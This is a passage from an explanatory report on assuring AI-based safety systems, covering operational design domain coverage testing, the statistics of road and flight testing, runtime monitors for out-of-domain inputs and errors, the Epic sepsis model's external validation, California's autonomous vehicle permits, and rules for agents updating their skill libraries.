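Developers can also check whether existing data follow the expected proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) checked eight variables in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a follow-up on aircraft collision avoidance. They first tried a standard significance test, but it was useless with nearly two million rows because it flagged even negligible differences. They then used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the expected share of each bin and *Q* is its share in the data. The divergence is 0 when the shares match, and they treated values of 0.5 or more as a failure.

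The data for altitude difference reached about 90% of the bins, but the divergence was 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution spanned 5,600 feet. On a second measure, Cramér's *V*, the same data scored 0.168, which counts as "good". By the paper's formula, a value that low means that the expected and actual shares of any altitude range differ by at most 8.4 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with such concentrated data. Four of the eight variables had data in every bin and passed both measures. The researchers assumed the expected distributions, so the results are weak evidence about real air traffic.

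### Searching near the edge

Randomly drawn scenarios rarely fall close to the ODD's boundary, where the system is often weakest. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes creating scenarios that approach or cross the boundary and measuring how performance declines. For the van, whose limit is 7.6 mm of rain per hour, testers might test the detector at 6, 7, 7.6 and 9 mm/h. If it misses too many pedestrians at 7 mm/h, the developer should lower the limit. The result at 9 mm/h also matters because the fallback may take place outside the ODD.

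Testers can find failures in fewer trials by moving towards conditions that have already produced them. But they can't then use the share of failures in those trials to estimate the failure rate in normal use. If a search produces 40 failures in 200 runs, the van will not necessarily fail on one journey in five, because the testers deliberately chose difficult cases.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Testers usually vary a few attributes that they expect to matter and assume that performance gets steadily worse as each one moves in one direction, but this was not always true in the Telegram experiment. The Alan Turing Institute warns that complete coverage of the boundary is difficult. In an ODD with ten attributes and five bins each, about 99.4% of the cells have at least one attribute in its highest or lowest bin, so almost every cell is near the edge.

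### Miles, scenarios and simulation

Road testing presents situations in their natural proportions, since the tester doesn't choose them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much road testing would be needed to show that autonomous cars cause deaths at no higher a rate than human drivers, who had caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States. By the same formula that gives 3,000 trials, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

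Assuming a perfect record is also optimistic. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve around 96 deaths.

At the time, Google's 55 autonomous cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. The argument is now partly out of date, because a larger fleet can drive the required distance much sooner. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour could cover 275 million miles in about five months. But the required distance hasn't changed, and the calculation assumes that the cars and conditions stay the same throughout.

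Kalra and Paddock found that measuring the rates of more common events takes far less driving. A few million miles could be enough to compare injury or crash rates if the cars performed perfectly. California's minimum of 50,000 test miles for passenger vehicles is still far too low for this. Driving that distance without a crash would show only that the cars crash less than once every 16,700 miles, while human drivers had one reported crash every 526,000 miles.

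RAND, the research organisation that published the study, suggested other methods in an announcement that the magazine Trebuchet reprinted. These included simulators, scenario testing and pilot studies. Scenario tests save miles because the tester doesn't have to wait for a rare event. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry once every 100,000 miles, and the van hits one pedestrian in every 1,000 such events. That makes one collision every 100 million miles. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take 300 million miles of road tests, or about 3,000 versions of the event in a simulator.

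Developers need real driving to check how often pedestrians step out and whether simulated results match real ones. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the developer thinks, there will be ten times as many collisions as calculated. The same happens if the van hits 1 in 100 real pedestrians rather than 1 in 1,000 because the simulated ones were easier to see.

Recordings of real driving can also reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the driving data fits into the developer's catalogue of scenario types. If a test driver meets a flood from a burst water main and the catalogue has no entry for it, the second measure falls, and the van's developer learns about a situation that every check based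 on the written ODD had missed.

### When the failure rate has to be extremely low

Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish this on its own. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require about 115,000 years of failure-free testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system.

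They also think testers underestimate how hard it is to show a rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers must draw the tests at random from an accurate model of real use, and the evaluator must judge every result correctly. Engineers must also rule out changes over time, such as errors that build up while the software is running.

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how aircraft makers combine tests with a detailed examination of the design. If this examination makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of about another 10*n*. They also don't need to prove a lifetime of safety before the first flight. If the few aircraft in service during the first year will fly 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to start. Experience from that year then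 supports the prediction for the next, when more aircraft are flying.

Koopman accepts this approach when it starts from well-founded confidence in the design, but objects when developers base it only on tests and accumulated experience. He also points out that early users take a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

This reply works much better for conventional software than for a neural network, because engineers cannot examine a network's design in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby say the necessary prior confidence can be difficult to establish for learned systems. They think valid statistical testing could be adequate where failures do limited harm. For more dangerous uses, they prefer surrounding the learned component with a simpler, conventionally engineered backup, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on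 the network.

A backup reduces the number of test trials only if testers assume that it fails independently of the main system, or can make the main system fail on purpose in realistic ways. Suppose the van's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a radar brake misses one in 1,000 of those, so the van hits one in a million. Testing the whole van directly would take about 3 million trials. If the two parts fail independently, testers can check each one separately with about 3,000. But heavy rain may affect both, so the radar has to be tested on cases where the network fails, and collecting 3,000 of those would take about 3 million encounters.

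## How a system detects that it has left its boundary

The van's test results apply only to the conditions its developer tested, and the van may encounter others in use. A *runtime monitor* detects this by measuring the current operating condition and comparing it with the boundary. If the condition is outside the boundary, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers the fallback.

A failure anywhere in this chain can leave a vehicle driving outside its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides a safety argument for automated trucks into the same steps. The developer has to show that the truck classifies each ODD attribute correctly, recognises from those values when it has left the ODD, and responds with a minimal risk manoeuvre. The paper suggests tracking, among other figures, how often trucks in service fail to detect snowfall, since the later steps cannot correct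 a wrong reading.

### A complete chain on a drone

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an implementation of most of this chain for a drone standing in for an air taxi. A neural network searches the drone's camera images for people on the landing pad. The network's ODD covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and a geofenced area.

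Satellite navigation gives the altitude above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so a program subtracts the height of the terrain to get the height above the ground, then compares the result with the limits. A second monitor checks each image for unusual brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges. A safety switch treats the network's detections as trustworthy only if both checks pass. The fallback is a human pilot, because the team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

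The researchers flew twelve flights, most of them over mannequins, and on some they deliberately broke the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In a sample of 587 images from all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images inside the ODD, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct. The limits clearly helped, although some of the excluded flights were far outside them.

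On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Height, speed and angle were within their limits, so the ODD monitor had no violation to detect. Brightness, saturation and contrast barely changed either. But the edge score stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison images from flights inside the ODD. A similar check might detect mud on the van's lens.

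### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three problems that a monitor might look for. Their application is a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to image *x* and Ω(*x*) for the correct answer. *O* is the set of images that comply with the ODD, and *D* is the set of images from the same distribution as the training data. The three problems are then:

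- an ODD violation, where *x* is outside *O*
- an unusual input, where *x* is inside *O* but outside *D*
- an error on a familiar input, where *x* is inside *D* but *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*)

An *ODD monitor* checks sensor readings against written rules, so engineers can verify it much like other software. An *input monitor* compares the image with the training data before the model processes it. Its usual name, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) monitor, is easy to confuse with ODD. An *error monitor* examines the model's internal activity or its output for signs of a wrong answer. Dario and colleagues call this "out-of-model-scope" monitoring, where the model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right.

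*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses that term differently, putting an image out of scope if the internal features that the model normally relies on are absent. Software can check for this warning sign during a flight, whereas Ω(*x*) is unknown on board.

### The landing experiment

Dario and colleagues, who presented the study in Lyon in August 2026, used artificial images of runways made with Google Earth Studio. The ODD allows distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and limits the aircraft's path and orientation. They kept only the 64% of the 12,212 available training images that met these limits. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

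To count as correct, a predicted box had to share with the true box at least 70% of the total area the two covered, and one false or missing box made the whole image count as wrong. By this strict standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the test images.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's recorded position and orientation. It had no weather data, so it could not check the ODD's requirement for clear conditions. The input monitor used the four image properties from the drone project and rejected extreme values. For the error monitor, the team recorded the values in the detector's last layer during correct training detections, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box.

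Since the ODD monitor's position data were exact, its results also show how the test images divide into four cases.

| Case | Share of test images | ODD monitor | Input monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD, correct | 63.9% | Silent | False alarm if the image looks unusual | Should be silent |
| Inside, wrong | 15.6% | Cannot detect it | Detects it only if the image looks unusual | Its main target |
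| Outside, correct | 15.9% | Alarm, at the cost of a correct answer | Alarm if the image looks unusual | Should be silent |
| Outside, wrong | 4.6% | Alarm | Alarm if the image looks unusual | May detect it |

The detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside the ODD and 20% of those inside, so in this experiment the boundary was a poor predictor of where the detector fails. The drone's boundary predicted failures much better, probably because the drone flew so far outside it.

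The ODD column is also correct only if the system measures the relevant condition. For the van in the flooded street, only a monitor that examines the image or the network might raise an alarm.

Dario and colleagues scored the monitors with three measures, each a share of all test images. *Safety gain* is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected, *residual hazard* is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted, and *availability cost* is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

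| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and the model had answered correctly on three-quarters of those. Their safety gain of 9.7% was only modestly better than the 8.2% expected from rejecting the same number of images at random. A pilot who used only the accepted images would still get a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. The error monitor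 did best relative to the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection. The team considers the availability too low for safety-critical use.

A second experiment added fog, noise, blur or extra brightness to the images but left the position data alone, so that the ODD monitor could not react. The input monitor caught every error under medium defocus blur, but only by rejecting every image. In the thickest fog, the detector was still correct on 71% of images, but the input monitor rejected 95% of them. The error monitor instead missed too many failures. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images and the error monitor caught about one failure in 17, perhaps because the noise disrupted the internal values it depends on. The team therefore recommends running the input monitor first and using the error monitor on the images it accepts.

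### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Engineers often use input monitors in the hope that unusual inputs and wrong outputs nearly always occur together. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this by simulating a perfect input monitor, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They tested two networks on each of 27 mixtures of ordinary test images and unusual ones.

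In most tests where the unusual images showed objects outside the network's categories, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were ordinary images that the network misclassified. The monitor should have done best in these tests, because a network that can only label images as cats or dogs is always wrong about a frog, so rejecting the frog is always justified. It missed more errors when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

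These results depend on the mixture of familiar and unknown inputs. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 familiar images wrong and is also given 1,000 images of unknown objects. A perfect input monitor catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. If there are only ten unknown objects, it catches 10 of 60, or 17%. Unusual inputs are normally rare in service, so the published figures probably overstate the share of errors that input monitors would catch there.

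The line between familiar and unusual is also arbitrary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and there was no obvious step at which the images became unusual. They recommend judging every monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's alarm threshold, uses the same standard.

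A system can also detect that it is in a familiar place where it has performed badly before. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) used recordings from a robot driving through an office building to find people. The program checks whether the surroundings resemble any it has already processed. If they don't, it prompts a human to assess how well the robot is doing. The human reported that the robot detected people well in corridors but badly in laboratories, where desks and chairs hid them. On the second trip, the program recognized the laboratory as familiar and still rated the robot incompetent there. The demonstration was small, and the program relies entirely on the human to judge the robot's competence in unfamiliar places.

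The software may fail to detect some unusual inputs. The National Academies point out that novelty detection works only if the network represents a new object differently from the objects it was trained on. If the network has not learned to distinguish a flooded street from a wet one, a monitor that uses the network's internal features cannot distinguish them either.

### Judging a batch without labels

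A hospital or city considering a model may want to know whether it works on their data overall. Measuring this directly requires correct labels, which can be expensive or take years to arrive. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs labels only for the developer's own data.

For each input, the filter calculates twelve signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two answers. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled data the developer has set aside, converts these signals into a probability that the answer is correct. The filter averages these probabilities over a dataset to estimate the classifier's accuracy. It does this for the labelled test set, giving *p*₁, and for the user's unlabelled data, giving *p*₂.

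The user chooses a margin *m*, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The filter starts from the hypothesis that the drop is larger than *m* and calculates

*t* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁ + *m*) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the probabilities in each dataset and *n* is the number of inputs. This is Welch's *t*-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. If *t* is above about 1.65, the filter rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level and returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that the model is worse or that there are too few data to tell.

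Suppose the estimates are 0.95 for the test set and 0.94 for the user's data, the margin is 0.03 and both standard deviations are 0.15. With 1,000 inputs in each set, *t* is 2.98 and the model is suitable. With 100 in each, *t* is 0.94 and the result is inconclusive.

The method relies on the estimated probabilities being right on average for both the user's data and the developer's. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about how the two differ. As a partial remedy, they suggest labelling a small sample of the user's data and using it to correct the margin. If the filter overestimates accuracy by 4 points on the user's data and 1 point on the test set, the margin of 3 points becomes 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. The model in the example then fails, as it should, because its true accuracy has dropped by 4 points.

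They tested the filter on satellite photographs, online comments and images of cells. For the satellite photographs, they ran nearly 29,000 comparisons with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, but it did so a few times for smaller drops. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the user's data, it returned "suitable" at least 80% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the comparisons reuse 46 samples of user data with different test sets and three trained versions of the model, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent trials. The experiments also left out the margin correction.

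The filter evaluates a whole batch of images at once, so it can't signal the van to brake. It can detect a drop in accuracy of a few points, which no single image would reveal, but because it averages over the batch, it can miss a complete failure in a rare condition. Pouget and colleagues say that their tests do not address safety-critical uses where each answer matters. Operators of safety-critical systems also need alarms on single inputs.

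### When most alarms are false

When the van rarely leaves its ODD, most alarms on single inputs can be false. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is outside the boundary, and a monitor catches 95% of these and gives a false alarm in 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are outside and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms, so only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

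An operator who gets more than ten false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms unread. If the monitor catches 95% of exits but the operator ignores half of all alarms, the two together catch 47.5%.

Automating the response avoids that problem but makes the choice of fallback harder. If the van stops after every alarm, it makes 999 unnecessary stops to respond to 95 real exits. This reduces total harm only if continuing outside the ODD is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. That is plausible on a quiet street but doubtful on a freeway, where a stopped vehicle is itself dangerous. Torens and colleagues make a similar point about air taxis, where a false alarm does no immediate harm while the aircraft can hover or land elsewhere but becomes dangerous once those options run out.

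The developer can have the system respond mildly at first, such as by slowing down, and stop only if a second check confirms the alarm. If the second check has the same error rates and fails independently, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. But glare that causes an error in one camera monitor may well cause one in another, so the second check should use a different sensor if possible. With a single monitor, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

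The 95% in this example is also the figure developers know least about. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that they can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary data, but nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the boundary. For simple ODD limits, developers can still calculate a minimum detection rate. If half of all exits are drives outside Germany and satellite navigation detects 99% of those, the monitor catches at least 49.5% of all exits.

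### Alarms that come too late

A monitor that checks 15 images a second and gives a false alarm on 1% of them will produce nine false alarms a minute. Waiting for several suspicious images in a row, or averaging the readings, reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The van's ODD limits rain to 7.6 mm/h averaged over one minute. If a cloudburst of 20 mm/h starts suddenly, the average takes almost 23 seconds to pass the limit. In that time, a van travelling at 30 km/h drives 190 metres through heavier rain than its developer meant it to handle.

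Averaging prevents rapid switching. A drone hovering near its 50-metre height limit may drift across it several times a minute, and a system that handed control back and forth each time would be hard for any pilot to use. Engineers can also prevent this by setting two limits, so that the network switches off above 50 metres and comes back on only below 47.

To leave time for a handover, the alarm has to come before the system reaches the boundary. If the drone is climbing at 2 m/s towards its 50-metre limit and the pilot needs five seconds to respond, the warning has to come at 40 metres. With the same margin above the 20-metre lower limit, only heights between 30 and 40 metres, a third of the ODD, would be free of warnings. A monitor that also measures the direction of travel can avoid most of these warnings, since a drone at 45 metres that is descending doesn't need one. *Runtime Monitors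 for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* trains monitors to predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

Prediction works for conditions that change gradually, but a car can enter a bank of fog within a second. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the car drives and a person must take over on request. According to UNECE, the UN body that publishes the regulation, displays the driver is using for other activities must switch off as soon as the car makes that request. The amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed for these systems to 130 km/h. If detecting the fog and handing over take ten seconds in total, a car at that speed travels 361 metres before the driver is in control.

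The car therefore has to start its own fallback in such cases. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that both the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. But a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 93 metres to stop from 130 km/h, so if it can see only 50 metres into the fog, it may hit a stationary vehicle even if the monitor raises the alarm at once. The developer would have to lower the speed limit in the ODD wherever fog can form suddenly, or obtain a warning from farther up the road.

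## Why permission to learn, evidence of competence and readiness to deploy are decided separately

Besides setting a speed limit for sudden fog, the van's developer has to decide whether to train the pedestrian detector on foggy images, whether test results show that the detector works in fog, and whether the van may make deliveries in fog. Each decision needs different information, and a mistake in each has different consequences, though people often treat all three as one decision about whether a system is "ready".

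*Learning eligibility* is permission to train or update a system on a task with particular data, feedback and safeguards. *Local competence evidence* is a set of test results showing that one version of a system meets a standard in one region of conditions. Those results put the region inside the evidenced envelope. *Deployment readiness* is the decision that a system, its operators and its safeguards may together enter real use within a stated scope.

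| | Learning eligibility | Local competence evidence | Deployment readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | May the team train or update the system on this task? | Does this version meet the standard in these conditions? | May this version enter use here, with these people and safeguards? |
| Inputs | Rights to the data, quality of the feedback, a safe place to learn, a way to undo an update | A frozen version, an evaluator, a reference distribution, enough independent trials | Competence evidence, a monitor, a fallback, trained staff, legal permission, an accountable owner |
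| Who usually decides | The development team and whoever controls the data | Testers outside the development team | The operator's management, and a regulator where the law requires one |
| Cost of a wrong yes | A breach of privacy, or a model that learns the wrong thing | Everyone who relies on the result trusts a false number | Injuries, or staff who waste their time on bad output |

These names are not established terms, but researchers draw similar distinctions under other names. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) covers part of learning eligibility. In the game Craftax, a language model judges which easier goals a learner should master before training on a harder one is likely to help. The learner's average success rate on those easier goals then influences whether it trains on the harder one. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision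 Systems* (2025), a review of software that schedules industrial work, distinguishes how close a system has come to real operating decisions from its authority to make them. It also calls for separate evidence that people can intervene and recover from failures. For AI agents, *READY or Not* (2026) separates measured results from assumptions about deployment.

### Why a yes to one is not a yes to another

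A system can be ready for training before it is competent, and its lack of competence is usually the reason to train it. Suppose the van's developer has 10,000 correctly labelled images of foggy streets, the right to use them and a closed track for trials. It has good reason to start training, even though the detector misses one in five pedestrians in fog.

A frozen model can also be competent in conditions where it should not be allowed to learn. Suppose the detector works well on dry days, but the only labels for new images come from its own predictions. Whenever it misses a pedestrian, the image is added to the training set labelled as an empty street, so each update teaches the detector to repeat its mistakes. Or the labels may be excellent, but the city that owns the recordings allows the developer to use them only for testing.

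Competence doesn't make a system ready for deployment either. The detector might pass every test in fog while the van has no sensor to detect fog thicker than the ODD allows. The developer may also have no tested way to stop the van safely, or nobody on duty to help when it stops.

An organisation can have trained staff, a working monitor, insurance and a named manager, and still own a detector that misses pedestrians. Readiness to deploy therefore depends partly on evidence of competence, which these other preparations do not provide. An operator can also be ready to deploy a frozen model that it has no permission to retrain.

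### A sepsis alert in one hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, which sells software for patient records, built a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

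In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the cases and only about one alert in eight was correct. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in just 183 of those 843 cases, so only about one alert in 38 was potentially useful.

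Later studies showed that the model's measured performance depends on the hospital and on which part of a patient's stay is tested. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found in a research letter that performance varied among nine hospitals in a single network, so a hospital can't rely on results even from others in its own network. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used records of about 77,000 adults in Michigan. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so a hospital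 that tested it on whole stays would have overestimated its value as an early warning.

In 2022, the health-news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan records predate that change, so these results don't apply to the retrained versions.

Epic's advice leaves each hospital to decide what learning to allow. Suppose a hospital already uses the alert, and it prompts early antibiotics for 60 patients who would otherwise have developed sepsis. The treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of them, so their records look like false alarms. A model that learns from those records will lower its scores for patients like those it helped. The hospital therefore approves training on records from before the alert was in use and refuses automatic updates from live records.

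The hospital then freezes the retrained model and runs it silently for several months, without showing its scores to clinicians. The hospital wants the model to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases before a doctor suspects them, and wants at least 25% of its alerts to be right. On the general wards, the model catches 65% of cases and 28% of its alerts are right. On the cancer ward, the figures are 40% and 15%. The hospital therefore has local evidence of competence only for the general wards.

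The hospital next calculates how much staff time the alerts will take. With 100 admissions a day to the general wards and sepsis in 7% of them, the model will catch about 4.5 cases a day and produce about 16 alerts. If a nurse needs 20 minutes for each alert, that is more than five hours of work a day. The hospital has a nurse free to do this during the day but nobody at night, so it decides to start with daytime alerts on the general wards, even though the model is just as accurate at night. It also has to name a doctor who is responsible for the alert and make sure that staff return to their routine checks when the software is down.

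### California's permits

California law separates the stages of permission. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* explains that, under the April 2026 rules, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. FreightWaves quotes a lawyer who calls this "crawl, walk, run" and contrasts it with the less prescriptive approach of at least 26 other states. FreightWaves also reports that heavy trucks must cover 100,000 of their 500,000 test miles in California, so most of the evidence may come from roads in other states.

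The permit to test with a safety driver comes closest to permission to learn. With the driver as the safeguard, the company can collect data and try new software on public roads before it has shown that the vehicle can drive alone. The match is loose because the state regulates driving, not training, so a company can retrain its software in an office without a permit. It still needs a safety case even for the first phase, because a test truck can also kill someone.

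The safety case has to cover hardware, software and operations, as Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reported. Several requirements have nothing to do with how well the software drives. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists some of them:

- People who drive or assist the vehicles remotely need training and have to meet licensing or permit rules.
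- The company must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds over a two-way link.
- When officials close off an emergency area, the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes.

A truck with a flawless driving record could fail all three.

The state can also narrow its permission later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions that the department may impose for public safety. The department learns about problems partly from the companies, whose reporting duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous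 vehicle apparently break a traffic law.

In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways after recent incidents, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's filed operational design domain had included freeways. The incidents were new evidence about the cars, but the ban changed only where they could go. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) makes the same distinction between monitoring, which shows how a system behaves, and assurance, which determines whether it may stay in use.

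Permission can also depend on politics and the courts. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in California (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). A few days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to have the state's driverless truck rules repealed (Popa, 2026; CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). If the union wins, the companies could lose their permits without any change in how well the trucks drive.

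### Two agents that learn without retraining

Some AI agents improve while the underlying model stays frozen. As they work, they add to a library of *skills*, which are written procedures, often with scripts. Someone still has to decide what may enter the library.

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when an agent's experience may change its skill library. After a task, the system divides the agent's work into subtasks, each with one objective and one main source of evidence about the outcome. It then assesses what caused each outcome. An agent may succeed because it followed a skill, found its own solution or was given a faulty test. Only a successful subtask that contains a reusable discovery can change the library. The system keeps failed and uncertain subtasks for diagnosis, but they cannot justify an edit on their own. It merges discoveries that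 support the same change, then makes the smallest edit that fits, creates a new skill or does nothing.

This rule governs learning eligibility, and the results show why it can't replace a test of competence. The researchers tried three models on two sets of computing tasks, and the overall success rate rose by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points in all six combinations. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 54.9% to 62.9% on medium tasks and fell from 40.7% to 34.0% on the 30 hardest. Every change to the library had passed the same rule, yet an operator who needed the agent for hard tasks would have done better with the old version.

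SkillsVote also decides separately which skills an agent sees before each task. In an analysis of the hard tasks, an agent shown the whole library gained 3.3 points on some tasks and lost 6.7 on others. When skills were selected first, the gain and the loss were both 6.0 points, so the library had no net effect. Because of the rule against learning from failure, a skill that gives bad advice can go uncorrected if the agent never finds a way around it, since no successful subtask exists to justify a correction.

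Diviner, an agent at Meta, investigates failures in the company's computing infrastructure. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent turns past mistakes into proposed changes to its skills, workflows and tools. Software first checks that a proposal is well formed and has an owner. It then replays past incidents with the old version and the new one, giving both the same alert and the same saved responses from diagnostic tools. The new version has to improve the cases it targets without making accuracy, speed or use of evidence materially worse on other cases.

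Passing the replay only makes a change eligible for review. The engineer who owns the skill inspects the change and the results, then approves, revises or rejects it. An approved change gets a new version number, and engineers can still switch it off. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them after replay, so the review held back some of them. A good reason not to publish automatically is that a replay cannot reproduce changed permissions, overloaded services or the timing of a live incident, and it lacks any evidence that nobody saved at the time.

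By the time of the paper, Diviner had gone through more than 100 update cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Measured quality was 20% to 40% higher for updated skills, but Ghosh and colleagues say this doesn't establish that the updates improve future investigations, because the mix of incidents may have changed and few had occurred since the updates. They want a test of old and new versions on later incidents that weren't used to create or replay the changes.

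Diviner is useful even though it finds the exact cause in only 45% of scored cases and a helpful direction in 60%. It cannot repair anything itself, and engineers check its findings before they act. The same accuracy would be alarming in an agent that could shut down servers. The standard for competence therefore depends on the role the operator gives the system. Diviner's accuracy also varies by type of incident. It found the exact cause in 55% of hardware and network failures but only 25% of failures from experiments and their rollout.

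### Four ways to judge readiness

Several proposals from 2026 try to make the deployment decision more systematic. They assess different things, so a high rating on one scale doesn't imply a high rating on another.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues that capability is not production readiness. His ProofAgent Index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests (*E*), the quality of its instructions and tools (*Q*), compliance with rules (*C*) and governance (*G*), which covers matters such as ownership and monitoring. With equal weights, the overall score is

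(*E* × *Q* × *C* × *G*)^(1/4)

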